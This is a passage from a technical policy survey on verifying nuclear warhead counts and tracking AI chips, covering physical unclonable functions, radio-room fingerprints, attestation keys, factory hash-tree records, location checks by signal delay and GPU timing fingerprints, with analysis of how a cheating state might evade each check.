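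DeLand and colleagues proposed using Sandia's reflective particle tag to identify each token. One of their reviewers said that the whole concept depends on this identifier and on the measures that reveal tampering. The resin patch identifies only the box, so a host that opens the box without leaving a trace can replace the sensor with a circuit that always shows a green light, and the patch will still match.

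The fingerprint is therefore on the token, which is much easier to inspect than a missile. The token contains no explosives and none of the host's secrets, so the inspector can make it, handle it freely and read it with an instrument that touches the surface. Tolk proposed that inspectors remove some tags at random and examine them at home, which is awkward when the tags are stuck to missiles but simple with tokens, because the inspector can take one away and leave a new one. But the host still has each token for years between visits, and can attack the sensor, clock and power supply that it now includes.

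Even a perfect token cannot show whether the object beside it is a weapon. The host could hide a real warhead elsewhere and put a mock-up in its place, and the numbers would still match. Glaser and colleagues acknowledge that the basic concept does not detect this. DeLand and colleagues suggest sealing the containers or taking radiation measurements of a random sample, but either would bring back some of the intrusion the buddy tag was meant to avoid.

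### A circuit inside the warhead

Forden's proposal for Sandia instead puts the identifier inside the weapon. The warhead would contain one PUF circuit for inspections and another that generates its key for decoding launch commands. Forden keeps the two separate so that a treaty partner who helps make the inspection circuit cannot obtain the launch key. The partners would also store the recorded responses in a sealed unit that neither could open alone. These measures protect the secrets, but a host that objects to a patch of resin on its missile would probably object far more to a jointly built circuit inside its warhead.

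Speed would be the reason to accept it. The circuit could respond wherever the warhead is. Radiation measurements may take only a minute each, but according to Forden they require the host to bring the warheads to a central place, which limits how many an inspector can check.

Forden calculates what the extra checks are worth, using the same arithmetic as the earlier example of 50 untagged items. If a host has secretly replaced K of its M warheads with dummies, and the inspector checks N at random, the chance of missing every dummy is

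P = (M − K)/M × (M − K − 1)/(M − 1) × … × (M − K − N + 1)/(M − N + 1)

With 50 checks in an arsenal of 1,550, the results are:

| Warheads replaced | Chance that the inspector misses them all |
|---|---|
| 1 | 97% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 21 | 50% |
| 89 | 5% |

The last row gives Forden's limit of 89 warheads, stated with 95 per cent confidence. A host that diverts a single warhead will almost certainly escape detection. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching it, the inspector would have to check 1,473 of the 1,550. In a footnote, Forden mistakenly takes the limit to mean that the host has only a 5 per cent chance of diverting any warhead undetected.

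Faster checks help against larger frauds. An inspector who checks 50 warheads has a 95 per cent chance of detecting the fraud if 89 are missing. Checking 200 would give the same chance if only 22 were missing. But the formula assumes that every check of a dummy exposes it. A host that can predict the circuit's responses, or move the circuit into the dummy along with something radioactive, would pass the inspection no matter how many warheads were checked. Forden also says that researchers still need to establish whether PUFs remain stable for the lifetime of a nuclear weapon.

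### Proving a physical fact from a distance

In 2015, Rührmair and other researchers proposed a "virtual proof of reality", in which a prover has to convince a distant verifier of a physical fact, for example that an object is at a certain temperature or that someone has destroyed it. The verifier keeps a private record of challenges and responses, as in Pappu's scheme, but for an object whose responses depend on the fact in question. The verifier does not rely on secret keys or trusted sensors at the prover's end.

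Philippe and d'Errico applied this approach to warhead inspections. They filled small glass vials with a clear gel containing tiny solid spheres and superheated droplets. Like Pappu's token, each vial turns laser light into its own speckle pattern. A neutron above a certain energy can make a droplet about 0.1 mm wide expand into a bubble about 0.6 mm wide. The bubble pushes nearby particles aside and permanently changes the pattern.

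To check that a container holds no uranium-235 or plutonium-239, the inspectors would put it between the vials and a source of neutrons whose energy is too low to form bubbles. Either material would undergo fission and give off higher-energy neutrons, some of which would form bubbles. If the speckle patterns have not changed, the inspectors can conclude that the container does not hold a warhead, without learning anything else about its contents. The host may supply the laser and camera, since an altered vial would produce the wrong speckle patterns.

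The vials also largely address the host's fear of hidden sensors, because they contain no electronics and the host can X-ray them and break open a random selection. In the experiment, neutrons from a generator changed the speckle as intended, but moving the laser by about 0.025 mm also changed it. The method is better at showing that nuclear material is absent than that it is present, because damage to a vial or fast neutrons from another source would also change the pattern. It would therefore be more useful to inspectors for checking supposedly empty containers than for recognising a mock-up.

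### A room as a fingerprint

Tobisch, Philippe and colleagues (2023), in *Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments*, applied the same idea to a whole room. Radio waves from an antenna bounce off the walls and everything inside, so the signal that reaches a second antenna changes if someone moves an object. The team included Rührmair, and the funders included the US National Nuclear Security Administration, according to *Monitoring nuclear weapons stockpiles with radio waves*, a press release from CASA, a research centre in Bochum.

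Because a single fixed signal would be easy to record and play back, the team added twenty small aluminium mirrors, each with a motor that can turn it to 200 positions. Each challenge specifies a position for every mirror, and the response is the signal strength at 100 frequencies between 3 and 9 gigahertz. During one visit, the inspector installs the equipment, records the responses to a secret list of random challenges, and seals the room. The inspector can then send challenges from home, perhaps one a minute. Most can be decoys that are not on the list, and the host cannot tell which answers the inspector can check.

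One query a minute for ten years is about 5.3 million queries. Setting the mirrors and taking a reading took 0.4 seconds, so recording that many responses would take 24 days. If only one query in a hundred is genuine, the inspector can record enough responses in about six hours.

The team tested the system in a 6-metre-long steel container holding empty steel drums. Over four weeks, responses to the same challenge differed much less than responses to different challenges. Moving one drum by about a millimetre changed the responses by more than three standard deviations above the average long-term variation. Moving it 7.5 mm had as much effect as removing it.

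This sensitivity helps catch a host that removes a warhead, but it could also cause false alarms. A 6-metre steel container grows by about 0.7 mm when it warms by 10°C, which is close to the movement the system detects. The test container stood indoors. Four weeks is also short compared with the years a warhead may stay in storage. Any repair inside the room would require another visit and a new set of recordings.

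### How long the host would need to learn the room

The host has the mirrors and antennas, so it can measure the responses to challenges of its own choosing for as long as the room stays intact. If it learns to predict the responses, it can empty the room and use a computer to generate them. Tobisch and colleagues estimate that the twenty mirrors give at least 8²⁰, or about 10¹⁸, distinguishable challenges, because a mirror has to turn by about 44 degrees to change the response enough. Recording all the responses at 0.4 seconds each would take almost 15 billion years. They also argue that a full simulation of the radio waves is impractical because it would involve about a trillion unknowns, a thousand times more than the largest simulations of this kind.

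Machine learning needs far less data. The team trained several kinds of model on up to 1.28 million responses, and a neural network did best. With sixteen or twenty mirrors, it could not fool the inspector after training on a million responses. But its errors fell steadily as the training data grew, and the team extrapolated that it would succeed with about 3 million responses for sixteen mirrors and 11 million for twenty. A host could collect 11 million responses in about eight weeks.

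The system as built would therefore not protect a room for the length of a treaty, but more mirrors would make the room harder to learn. If the two estimates lie on a power law, the data needed grows roughly as the number of mirrors to the power 5.8. In ten years of continuous measurement, a host could collect about 790 million responses, enough to learn a room with around 42 mirrors. If a better method needed only a tenth as much data, the inspector would need about 62 mirrors. These figures are rough because they extrapolate far beyond the data, and the history of arbiter PUFs is a good reason to allow a wide margin. The host could also record more than signal strength, or build the physics of the mirrors into its model.

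An easier attack would be to spy on the set-up visit. The inspector records the secret list inside the host's building, so a hidden camera watching the mirrors would reveal every challenge to the host. After the inspector left, the host could measure the correct responses and then remove the warheads. Tobisch and colleagues mention that the inspector could prepare a storage container elsewhere and bring it to the site, which would also make it easier to exclude cameras. To make the inside harder to copy, they suggest adding crumpled balls of aluminium foil just before sealing the container.

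### What a successful check proves

An attached tag identifies the same item, a buddy tag supports a count, and a radio fingerprint indicates that nothing has moved in one room. The differences matter most when the host does something that only one of them would reveal. The table assumes that nobody has copied a tag or learned to predict the room's responses:

| What the host does | Tag attached to the casing | Buddy tag | Radio fingerprint |
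|---|---|---|---|
| Adds an extra weapon at a declared site | Detected if the inspector finds the weapon | Detected if the inspector visits and the site has no spare token | Detected only if the weapon enters the monitored room |
| Replaces the contents of a casing with a dummy | Missed | Missed | Detected if the swap happens after enrolment |
| Moves a weapon for honest reasons | Allowed, but the inspector can follow the weapon | Allowed, and the inspector learns little | Raises an alarm |

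A buddy tag suits weapons that often move between bases, while a radio fingerprint suits weapons the host expects to leave untouched. Neither proves that the object was a real warhead to begin with.

Using a separate container for the radio system creates another weakness, because a host might be able to move the warheads to another site without changing the responses. Steel keeps the radio waves inside, so the responses depend on the container and its contents but not on its location. The host would have to move the container very carefully, with everything inside fixed in place. A motion sensor like the buddy tag's, attached to the outside, could detect the move.

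## Serial numbers, keys and factory records for AI chips, 2023 to 2026

An inspector can't seal a working data centre for ten years, as one might seal a store of warheads, because technicians replace failed processors and owners sell old ones and install new models. To account for the processors, the inspector has to recognise each one wherever it turns up. Chips already contain digital identifiers that could help. These are easy to read, but a host can fake some of them just by replaying a recording.

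### What an agreement would count

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers rules for AI projects that use thousands of chips for several months. It divides the inspector's job into checking what the host declares about its computing and checking that the host has no undeclared computing. The second task is harder, because even perfect monitoring of the declared chips would not reveal a hidden data centre. An inspector therefore has to know how many chips exist and where each one went.

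*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips and their supply chain instead of searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to detect, because several data centres can train one model together and the supply chain for AI chips is narrow. Inspectors would first locate the chips, through declarations and visits or by monitoring the factories, and then make sure that none disappears.

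Both reports also discuss "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a registry of what its chips have done to show that too little chip time is unaccounted for to allow a violation. Ten thousand processors running for 30 days provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If the host can document 7 million, the remaining 200,000 equal only about 280 processors running all month. But if the host has replaced 1,000 of the processors with dummies and moved the real ones elsewhere, those provide another 720,000 chip-hours a month that no registry includes. An identifier should stop an inspector from counting a dummy as a real processor, or the same processor twice, and should show who last held a missing one.

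Smugglers may already have tried this kind of substitution. *Pass the Chip Security Act*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, describes a US prosecution in which the defendants allegedly set out dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to remove and attach labels. If the allegations are true, they show how little protection a label on a server's case provides against even the simplest form of transfer.

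*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judges that physical inspections could begin immediately if the host allowed them. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras. Checking chips from a distance would require new chips, or a second processor beside each existing one, and probably better protection against tampering. Like a PUF on a separate chip, a second processor identifies only itself, and the host might move it. One remedy is an enclosure that destroys the AI chip if it detects tampering. The report estimates that developers could design and test one version of such a security device in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

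Baker and colleagues outline a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, but expect a host to be able to get around both built-in features and attached devices until research makes substantial progress. For built-in features, they count untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges and warn that states may need to replace insecure chips. Their research problems include how to scan a finished chip and check that its layout matches the agreed design. A solution would help inspectors find the bad PUFs that van Dijk and Rührmair described, along with any other circuit that reports a false identity.

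### Numbers burned into fuses

The simplest identifier inside a chip is a factory number. Cankaya's blog post *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* describes the standard version, the electronic chip ID. The factory writes it by blowing microscopic fuses while the chip is still part of a silicon wafer. The number typically records the production lot, the wafer and the chip's position on it. An inspector can read it by connecting an adapter to four or five test pins on the circuit board, without opening the chip's package.

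Cankaya infers that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's AI processors, puts such numbers on all its chips and records them. His reasons are that the standard is more than ten years old and that factories need the numbers to trace faults. This is a reasonable guess, but Cankaya cites no TSMC document that confirms it.

Cankaya argues that a blown fuse cannot be restored, so an attacker can corrupt a number but cannot change it to an arbitrary value without rebuilding the circuit. However, an attacker may only need to turn it into one other valid number. Suppose a blown fuse reads as 1, and two neighbouring chips come from columns 4 and 5 of a wafer, written as 0100 and 0101. Blowing one more fuse in the first chip gives it the second chip's number. The maker can prevent this by permanently disabling the circuit that blows the fuses. It can also store each bit as a pair,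 01 or 10, so that any extra blown fuse produces 11, which is invalid.

A host can also fake a serial number without altering the fuses, because the number is the same at every reading and anyone who has read it once can repeat it. A small circuit between the test pins and the processor could return any number the host has recorded, and a host with its own factory could burn one number into thousands of new chips. Cankaya points out that a laboratory can tell when someone has opened and resealed a chip's package, perhaps from traces of acid, though Cankaya found no published work that used acid traces to detect tampering. Those checks are meant to detect changes to a genuine chip, and a fake chip made with a copied number would have no such damage.

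The fuse number is still useful for finding the right record, like the serial number that Fetter and Garwin wanted beside each tag.

### Keys that sign a fresh question

An attestation key prevents the simple replay. The chip holds a secret number, the private key, and the maker certifies a matching public key that anyone may see. Nvidia, for example, burns a private key into the fuses of each H100 processor at the factory. A check has three steps:

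1. The inspector sends the chip a new random number.
2. The chip combines it with a description of its own state, such as which software it has loaded, and signs the result with the private key.
3. The inspector uses the public key to check the signature, and the maker's certificate to check that the public key belongs to a genuine chip.

The random number is new each time, so a recording of an earlier answer is useless. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* discusses Nvidia's Confidential Computing as a way for two countries to evaluate a model together. It could ensure that only code approved by both countries runs, without giving either access to the other's data. But according to the report, existing AI chips are probably not secure enough against a well-resourced state.

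If the host extracts the private key, it can use any computer to produce valid signatures. The report identifies this as the main security problem for checking a chip's location remotely. The inspector could not tell that the key had been stolen, because the signatures would look the same as genuine ones. Deriving the key from a PUF instead of storing it in fuses would not rule out extraction, because the laser attacks described earlier work while a chip is using its key.

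An attacker may not need to steal the keys, because a factory that creates them on its own computers and then writes them into the chips can keep a copy of every one. A chip can instead generate its key internally and release only the public half. But the inspector then has to trust that the factory built the generator as designed, so a dishonest maker is still a problem.

The host can also relay each question from a dummy at the declared site to the genuine processor at a secret one. Only the extra delay or an inspection inside the server could reveal this.

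A cheating host would therefore have to fake each of these identifiers differently. It can repeat a factory number after reading it once. It can imitate a key only by extracting the key from each chip, recording it at the factory or keeping the genuine chip connected. If the inspector measures a fingerprint from outside, the host must build an object that gives the right reading. No one has shown how to measure the silicon of a working AI processor from outside in a data centre, whereas an inspector can check an attestation key from thousands of miles away.

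Remote checks have one large advantage over tags on missiles, because a server could query a million processors at once and immediately detect any two that reported the same identity. But a host has no reason to let its undeclared processors respond, so remote checks cannot find them, though they can show that a declared processor has stopped responding.

### A factory record that nobody can quietly edit

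An inspector needs a trustworthy list of all existing processors to know how many are missing. Cankaya proposes that TSMC publish a cryptographic commitment to its production records, a short number that commits the company to their contents without revealing them.

Cankaya is concerned about insiders. In August 2025, Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, over the alleged theft of secrets about a new production process. Investigators found that they had photographed more than 1,000 confidential images from TSMC screens. Cankaya reasons that an insider with that kind of access might also alter a database to hide chips that smugglers had diverted.

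The commitment relies on a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short number. Changing the data even slightly gives an unrelated number, and nobody can feasibly find two sets of data that give the same one. A hash tree applies the function in layers. For four chips with records r₁ to r₄, the calculation is

h₁ = H(r₁), h₂ = H(r₂), h₃ = H(r₃), h₄ = H(r₄)

h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂), h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄)

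root = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

TSMC would publish only the root. If someone later edited the third chip's record, h₃, h₃₄ and the root would all change, and the new root would not match the published one. To prove that the third chip was on the list, TSMC would show an inspector r₃, h₄ and h₁₂, and the inspector would recalculate the root. With a million chips, the proof would need only about 20 hashes. Certificate Transparency, a public system for detecting fraudulent website certificates, has used the same structure since 2013 and has logged more than 2.5 billion certificates.

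Publishing the root alone reveals nothing sensitive, as Cankaya says, but a proof about one chip could reveal more. If chip numbers follow a known pattern, someone who receives h₄ could hash likely numbers until one matches, and learn the fourth chip's number. TSMC could prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before hashing it.

The tree protects the list only from the day TSMC publishes the root. If the factory left 10,000 chips off the list, the root would look just as valid. The factory could also list numbers for chips it had not yet made, and burn those numbers into secret chips later. Cankaya calls a false original list a "somewhat contrived" threat, because someone would have had to make secret chips before governments wanted them, and pressure TSMC without anyone noticing. That argument is fairly strong for processors TSMC has already made for American companies,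 but much weaker for a state that makes processors in its own factories and expects a treaty, which would have a motive to falsify the list and would control it from the first entry.

Inspectors could check the list for omissions. If each number records a position on a wafer, a missing chip leaves a gap that the factory would have to explain. A cheat could avoid such gaps by omitting whole wafers. A wafer holds roughly 60 of the largest AI processors, so making 10,000 takes at least 170 wafers, and more once the factory has discarded faulty processors. Inspectors could compare the list with the records of the companies that supply the wafers, package the chips and make their memory. The host might control those companies too, but then more people would have to keep the secret.

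The root also doesn't show how many chips are on the list, because Cankaya would let TSMC keep the size of each batch private. To get a total, an inspector has to see the full list, which Cankaya suggests showing to inspectors with security clearance if needed. The full list records what the factory made but not where the chips went. To trace custody, Cankaya cites a 2019 proposal by Zhang and Guin in which each company that handles a chip signs its number when passing it on. The last signature shows who was responsible for a missing chip, provided that the chip under the inspector's adapter really has the number it reports.

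### The cost of one copy and of ten thousand

Unlike hiding one nuclear missile, hiding one AI processor gains a state almost nothing, because large AI projects use thousands of them. The comparison that follows is based on assumed prices, not test results.

Ten thousand copies would cost $30 billion at $3 million each, the price assumed earlier for missile tags. If an AI processor costs $30,000, 10,000 processors would cost $300 million, a hundredth as much.

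The cost of developing an attack matters much less for chips than for missiles, because it is spread over more copies. If a state spends $100 million on a laboratory and a method, that adds $2 million to each of fifty missiles but only $10,000 to each of 10,000 processors. Methods that are expensive to invent but cheap to repeat are particularly dangerous for chips. Recording keys at the factory is one such method, because once the factory has installed the recording system, another stolen key costs almost nothing. Cutting circuits with an ion beam is a much smaller threat, since someone has to repeat the work on every chip.

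The price of the cheapest alternative also limits what a host would pay to forge a chip's identity. According to Cankaya, US authorities in December 2025 shut down a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 processors to China. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 processors. A state that can buy smuggled processors would not spend more than the smuggler's mark-up on forgery. Stricter export controls would make forgery more attractive relative to smuggling.

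Large-scale cheating is also easier to detect by sampling. Suppose a host declares a million processors and replaces 10,000 with dummies that pass the remote check. An inspector who takes 300 at random to a laboratory has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one dummy, if the laboratory recognises every dummy it examines. Destroying all 300 would cost $9 million. The inspector can therefore examine a few processors slowly and thoroughly, as Tolk suggested for missile tags, and use keys for quick checks on the rest.

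The advantage may not last, because better algorithms let a developer do the same work with less computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists such improvements among the main difficulties of verification. If 300 processors were eventually enough for a violation, the inspector would have to examine about 10,000 of the million for the same 95 per cent chance, which would make the economics of chips more like those of missiles.

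### Chip-tracking law in December 2026

American lawmakers have approached the problem through export controls, so their proposals target smugglers, not a state that has agreed to inspections. The main proposal is the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026).

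The detailed wording is in Huizenga (2026), *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, a version that a Michigan congressman offered in June for the annual defence bill. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Secretary would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI data-centre chips that companies export or move within a foreign country. The broad definition includes periodic audits at the customer's site, periodic statements by a trusted American company that all the chips are accounted for, and signals exchanged with a server at a known place to check a chip's location.

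Those company statements are called attestations, but they are declarations by people and involve no attestation key, so an exporter might comply without any cryptographic proof of which chip is which. Under its own terms, the amendment also does not direct the Secretary to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware. It would not by itself lead to a PUF, a protective coating or a better-protected key.

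The Secretary could keep a record of each covered chip, its location and its current user. The amendment would exempt companies that only manufacture chips, such as TSMC, from the security-mechanism requirements. But a separate clause would let the Secretary demand information for the record from anyone involved in manufacturing an exported chip. The Secretary could probably use that power to ask for factory numbers, although the text mentions neither these nor a published commitment. The requirements would not apply to chips inside the United States, so the record would be incomplete for a treaty that limited both American and foreign computing.

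In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), its cost estimate for the committee's version of the bill, the Congressional Budget Office expected the Commerce Department to need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031. Ten people could write rules and process licences but could hardly inspect the world's data centres, so companies would presumably do most of the checking.

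Industry has given mixed accounts of whether tracking is possible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster's account is second-hand and comes from a supporter of the bill, but it is plausible because a location signal needs only software and a key. It is harder to know whether that key would stay secret in a state's laboratory, and Nvidia's reported reassurance did not cover this.

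The Commerce Department has meanwhile tightened other controls. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a rule that took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 H100 processors. Linked data centres count as one. None of the main changes in the summary concerns chip identity, but the limit is hard to enforce without a reliable count of the processors in each building.

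On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding a group of chip bills to the defence package, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include three export-control bills, and that Congress might release the package within days. Chip tracking was therefore close to becoming law but was still a proposal, and its final wording could differ from the June amendment.

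The June wording would also require the Commerce Secretary to estimate, within two years, the cost of tampering with chips or bypassing their security "at-scale". Nobody has published such an estimate for the attestation keys in current AI processors.

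## Fingerprinting AI processors by their timing, 2022 to 2026

A host that extracts a processor's attestation key can move the processor elsewhere and leave a dummy at the declared site that uses the key to answer the inspector's questions. Some researchers therefore want to recognise a processor by how it runs instead of by a key it stores. Most AI processors are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which divide their work among many similar units (132 in an Nvidia H200). Two GPUs of the same model are nominally identical, but their units take slightly different times to do the same task and so finish in a different order. Ordinary software can measure these differences on processors already in use, without any change to the hardware.

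The results of a GPU's calculations are much less useful than its timing for telling individual GPUs apart. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes small rounding errors whose pattern is the same on every GPU of a given model but differs between models. These errors could show that a host has swapped an expensive GPU model for a cheaper one, but not that it has swapped one H200 for another.

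### From web tracking to racing threads

*DRAWNAPART* (Laor, Mehanna and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method as a warning about privacy. It showed that a website could track visitors by their GPUs, even when their computers had the same hardware and software. A script on the page has the GPU draw several points at once, with a slow calculation attached to one of them. The drawing time then depends mainly on the GPU unit that handles that point. The script repeats this with other points, and the list of times is the fingerprint.

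In the laboratory, the method identified the right computer among ten with the same Nvidia GPU 95.8 per cent of the time. Among 23 computers with the same model of Intel graphics, the best result was 63.7 per cent. When Laor and colleagues swapped the processors of two computers, each fingerprint moved with its processor. They then added the method to an existing tracking program and tested it on volunteers' computers. For a website visited once a week, it raised the median time the program could follow a browser from 17.5 days to 28.

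A tracker can use an unreliable clue because it has many others, such as screen size and browser settings, but an inspector would need a much steadier fingerprint. Laor and colleagues trained a program to recognise ten Intel computers, but its accuracy was only 50.3 per cent after the computers restarted. Some computers' fingerprints stayed the same, while others' changed at every restart. In another test, a new version of Chrome cut accuracy from about 90 per cent to about 60. Training on several versions brought it back to around 90.

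They also tried a faster method based on threads, which are small tasks that a GPU runs side by side. The threads race to take a lock that only one can hold at a time, and the order in which they succeed is the fingerprint. This method identified the ten Intel computers with 98 per cent accuracy in 150 milliseconds. Laor and Oren later used a similar race in *LockedApart* on six computers with identical Nvidia GPUs. It was 16 times as fast as DrawnApart and 1.5 times as accurate in Chrome, though it still often misidentified the computer.

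Hohentanner, Kemmerzell and Florschütz (2025), in *Unveiling Privacy Risks in WebGPU through Hardware-based Device Fingerprinting*, replaced the lock with a shared counter. Each thread records the counter's value and adds one to it, so the recorded numbers give the order in which the threads arrived. Their program picked the right device from a pool of 500 with 70 per cent accuracy, compared with 0.2 per cent for guessing. They also collected more than two million fingerprints and found that accuracy stayed stable under various conditions. The test was much larger than DrawnApart's laboratory work, but an error rate of 30 per cent is still far too high for an inspector.

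### A race that the inspector sets

Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, adapted the counter race to AI processors. A host could record the result of a fixed race and replay it, so their version varies the race using a seed, a number that the inspector's server chooses. The seed determines which thread in each unit takes part in each round and how long it waits before accessing the counter. The same seed gives similar results each time on one GPU but different results on another. In effect, the software turns the GPU into a strong PUF, with the seed as the challenge and the order of arrival as the response.

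Before the chips go on sale, a trusted party enrols each one by running the race with a set of random seeds. As in Pappu's scheme, the server later uses each seed only once.

Tee and Happel tested the race on 24 H200 processors rented from a cloud provider. They used two seeds and ran each ten times on every processor, which made 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds. To compare two runs, they added up the differences between the recorded counter values:

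d = Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the values in position i of the two runs, and a smaller d means a closer match. For each processor and seed, they used eight of the ten runs as the enrolment and the other two as later readings, then repeated the comparison with the runs divided differently. A single later run was closest to an enrolled run from the right processor 98.8 per cent of the time. Using the better match from two later runs identified the right processor every time. A separate test with eight processors and sixteen seeds confirmed that changing the seed clearly changes the fingerprint.

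This is the best published result for GPUs of one model that are used to train AI, and it needed no machine learning, but it covers only 24 processors. Tee and Happel give a 95 per cent confidence interval of 98.5 to 100 per cent for the paired runs, which is about what 240 independent trials would give. Repeated runs on one processor are not independent evidence that its fingerprint is unique, because they all compare it with the same few processors. The 24 processors form 276 pairs. If 1 per cent of all pairs of H200s were too alike to tell apart, and the pairs were independent, a sample of 276 would contain no such pair about 6 per cent of the time. At that rate, each processor in a stock of 10,000 would have about 100 look-alikes. A host could search its stock for one, leave it at the declared site and move the enrolled processor elsewhere.

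The test was also easier than an inspector's task. Choosing the closest match always picks one of the 24 processors, even if the reply came from a processor that nobody had enrolled. An inspector checking whether a processor is number 417 needs a threshold for how close the reply must be, which Tee and Happel did not set. They found that runs on the same processor were usually alike but occasionally differed a lot. A threshold loose enough to accept those runs might also accept some other processors. If genuine processors failed as often as single runs did in the test, a check of 10,000 would produce about 120 false alarms.

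### How far away is the reply?

The fingerprint is meant to improve checks on where a chip is. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, explains the principle in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km a second, or 200 km per millisecond, so if a message takes T milliseconds each way, the greatest possible distance in kilometres is

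D = 200 × T

If a reply arrives after 8 milliseconds, the signal took at most 4 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 800 km. A host can make a chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but it cannot make a signal travel faster than light. If servers in several places measure the delay, the chip must lie where the circles around them overlap.

In practice the circles are larger than they need to be, because internet traffic takes detours. IAPS gives the example of a packet that travels 11,050 km between Moscow and New York, which are about 7,500 km apart. A host with a private fibre line can avoid much of that delay and so make a chip seem closer than it is. A radio link could save even more time, since radio waves travel at about 300,000 km a second. The inspector could assume that higher speed for every chip, but IAPS found that the test might then fail to confirm the location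 of correctly declared chips more than half the time. IAPS estimates that these methods are usually precise to between 10 and 1,000 km, which is often enough to identify a country.

According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), a rudimentary version already works on H100 processors, and Nvidia is developing its own version, which measures delays to servers that Nvidia runs. In these schemes, the chip identifies itself with an attestation key. Tee and Happel want to replace the key with the fingerprint because a state with a laser microscope or an ion beam might extract the key.

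But their race takes far longer than the signal's journey. If the calculation takes c milliseconds, the time until the reply arrives is

t = 2D/200 + c

Any millisecond that the host can save in the calculation is a millisecond that the signal can spend travelling, half of it in each direction. A change of 1 per cent in a 2.9-second run is 29 milliseconds, which allows another 14.5 milliseconds each way, or about 2,900 km of fibre. Larger savings would soon make the check useless:

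| Time saved on the run | In milliseconds | Extra distance the host can hide |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.9 | 290 km |
| 1% | 29 | 2,900 km |
| 5% | 145 | 14,500 km |
| 7% | 203 | 20,300 km |

A host that ran the race 7 per cent faster than at enrolment could put the processor almost anywhere on Earth, because no two places are much more than 20,000 km apart. The host might gain that time by overclocking the processor (raising its clock speed) or by writing more efficient code. Tee and Happel name both risks but did not measure how much time a host could save. The same problem arises without cheating if the running time naturally varies, because the server has to allow for the slowest honest run. To locate a processor to within 100 km, the server would need to predict the running time to within a millisecond, or about one part in 2,900.

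Using two runs to reach 100 per cent accuracy makes the margin worse. The server would have to require both results in a single reply, which takes 5.8 seconds, so a 1 per cent saving in time would cover a distance of 5,800 km. If the server instead sent the same seed separately for each run, the host would already have it before the second request. The real processor could then compute the answer on another continent and send it to the dummy in advance.

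A shorter race would help a great deal. The DrawnApart prototype took 150 milliseconds, and a 1 per cent change in that time corresponds to a distance of only 150 km. But a shorter race also collects less information, and nobody has shown how short it can be on an H200 before its accuracy falls.

The fingerprint secures the location only if it is part of the reply that the server times. If the server instead timed a quick signed reply to find the distance and then asked for the fingerprint with no time limit, a host that had stolen the key could have a nearby dummy answer the timed question and send the fingerprint request to the real processor far away.

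### Maps of delay inside the chip

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) measures how long each unit of a GPU takes to fetch data from different parts of the memory. The units fetch data one at a time, and the program counts the ticks of the processor's clock, or cycles, until the data arrives. The delay is longer when the unit is further from that part of the memory on the chip. The result is a map of every unit's delays, which any customer renting the GPU can make without special access.

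The map was steady over a short period. Alpay and Alpay ran an RTX 5090, a desktop GPU, at full load for six hours and made a map about once a minute. A typical unit's delay varied by 0.09 cycles, or 0.025 per cent, and every map had a correlation of more than 0.9997 with the first. The fingerprint therefore did not depend on the machine being idle. The median temperature was 62°C, and the test did not cover large temperature changes or years of use.

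Alpay and Alpay also tested whether the maps could distinguish two processors, an RTX 5090 with 170 units and an RTX PRO 6000 with 188. They took each unit's delays separately, removed any difference in average or scale, and looked for the unit with the closest match. For all 358 units, the closest match was on the same processor. Because the two processors are different products, which an inspector could tell apart by counting the units, this result does not show that the method can distinguish two processors of the same model. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge this and rely on earlier research for the claim that it can.

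*Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (Alpay and Başaran, 2026), from the same month, tested this on a very small scale by mapping two L40s, a model built for data centres. Their average delays were almost the same, at 277.5 and 277.8 cycles, but the correlation between their maps was only 0.63, and a program told them apart every time. The maps also stayed the same after an hour at full load. Two processors of one model can therefore have clearly different maps, though one pair cannot show how often others would be alike.

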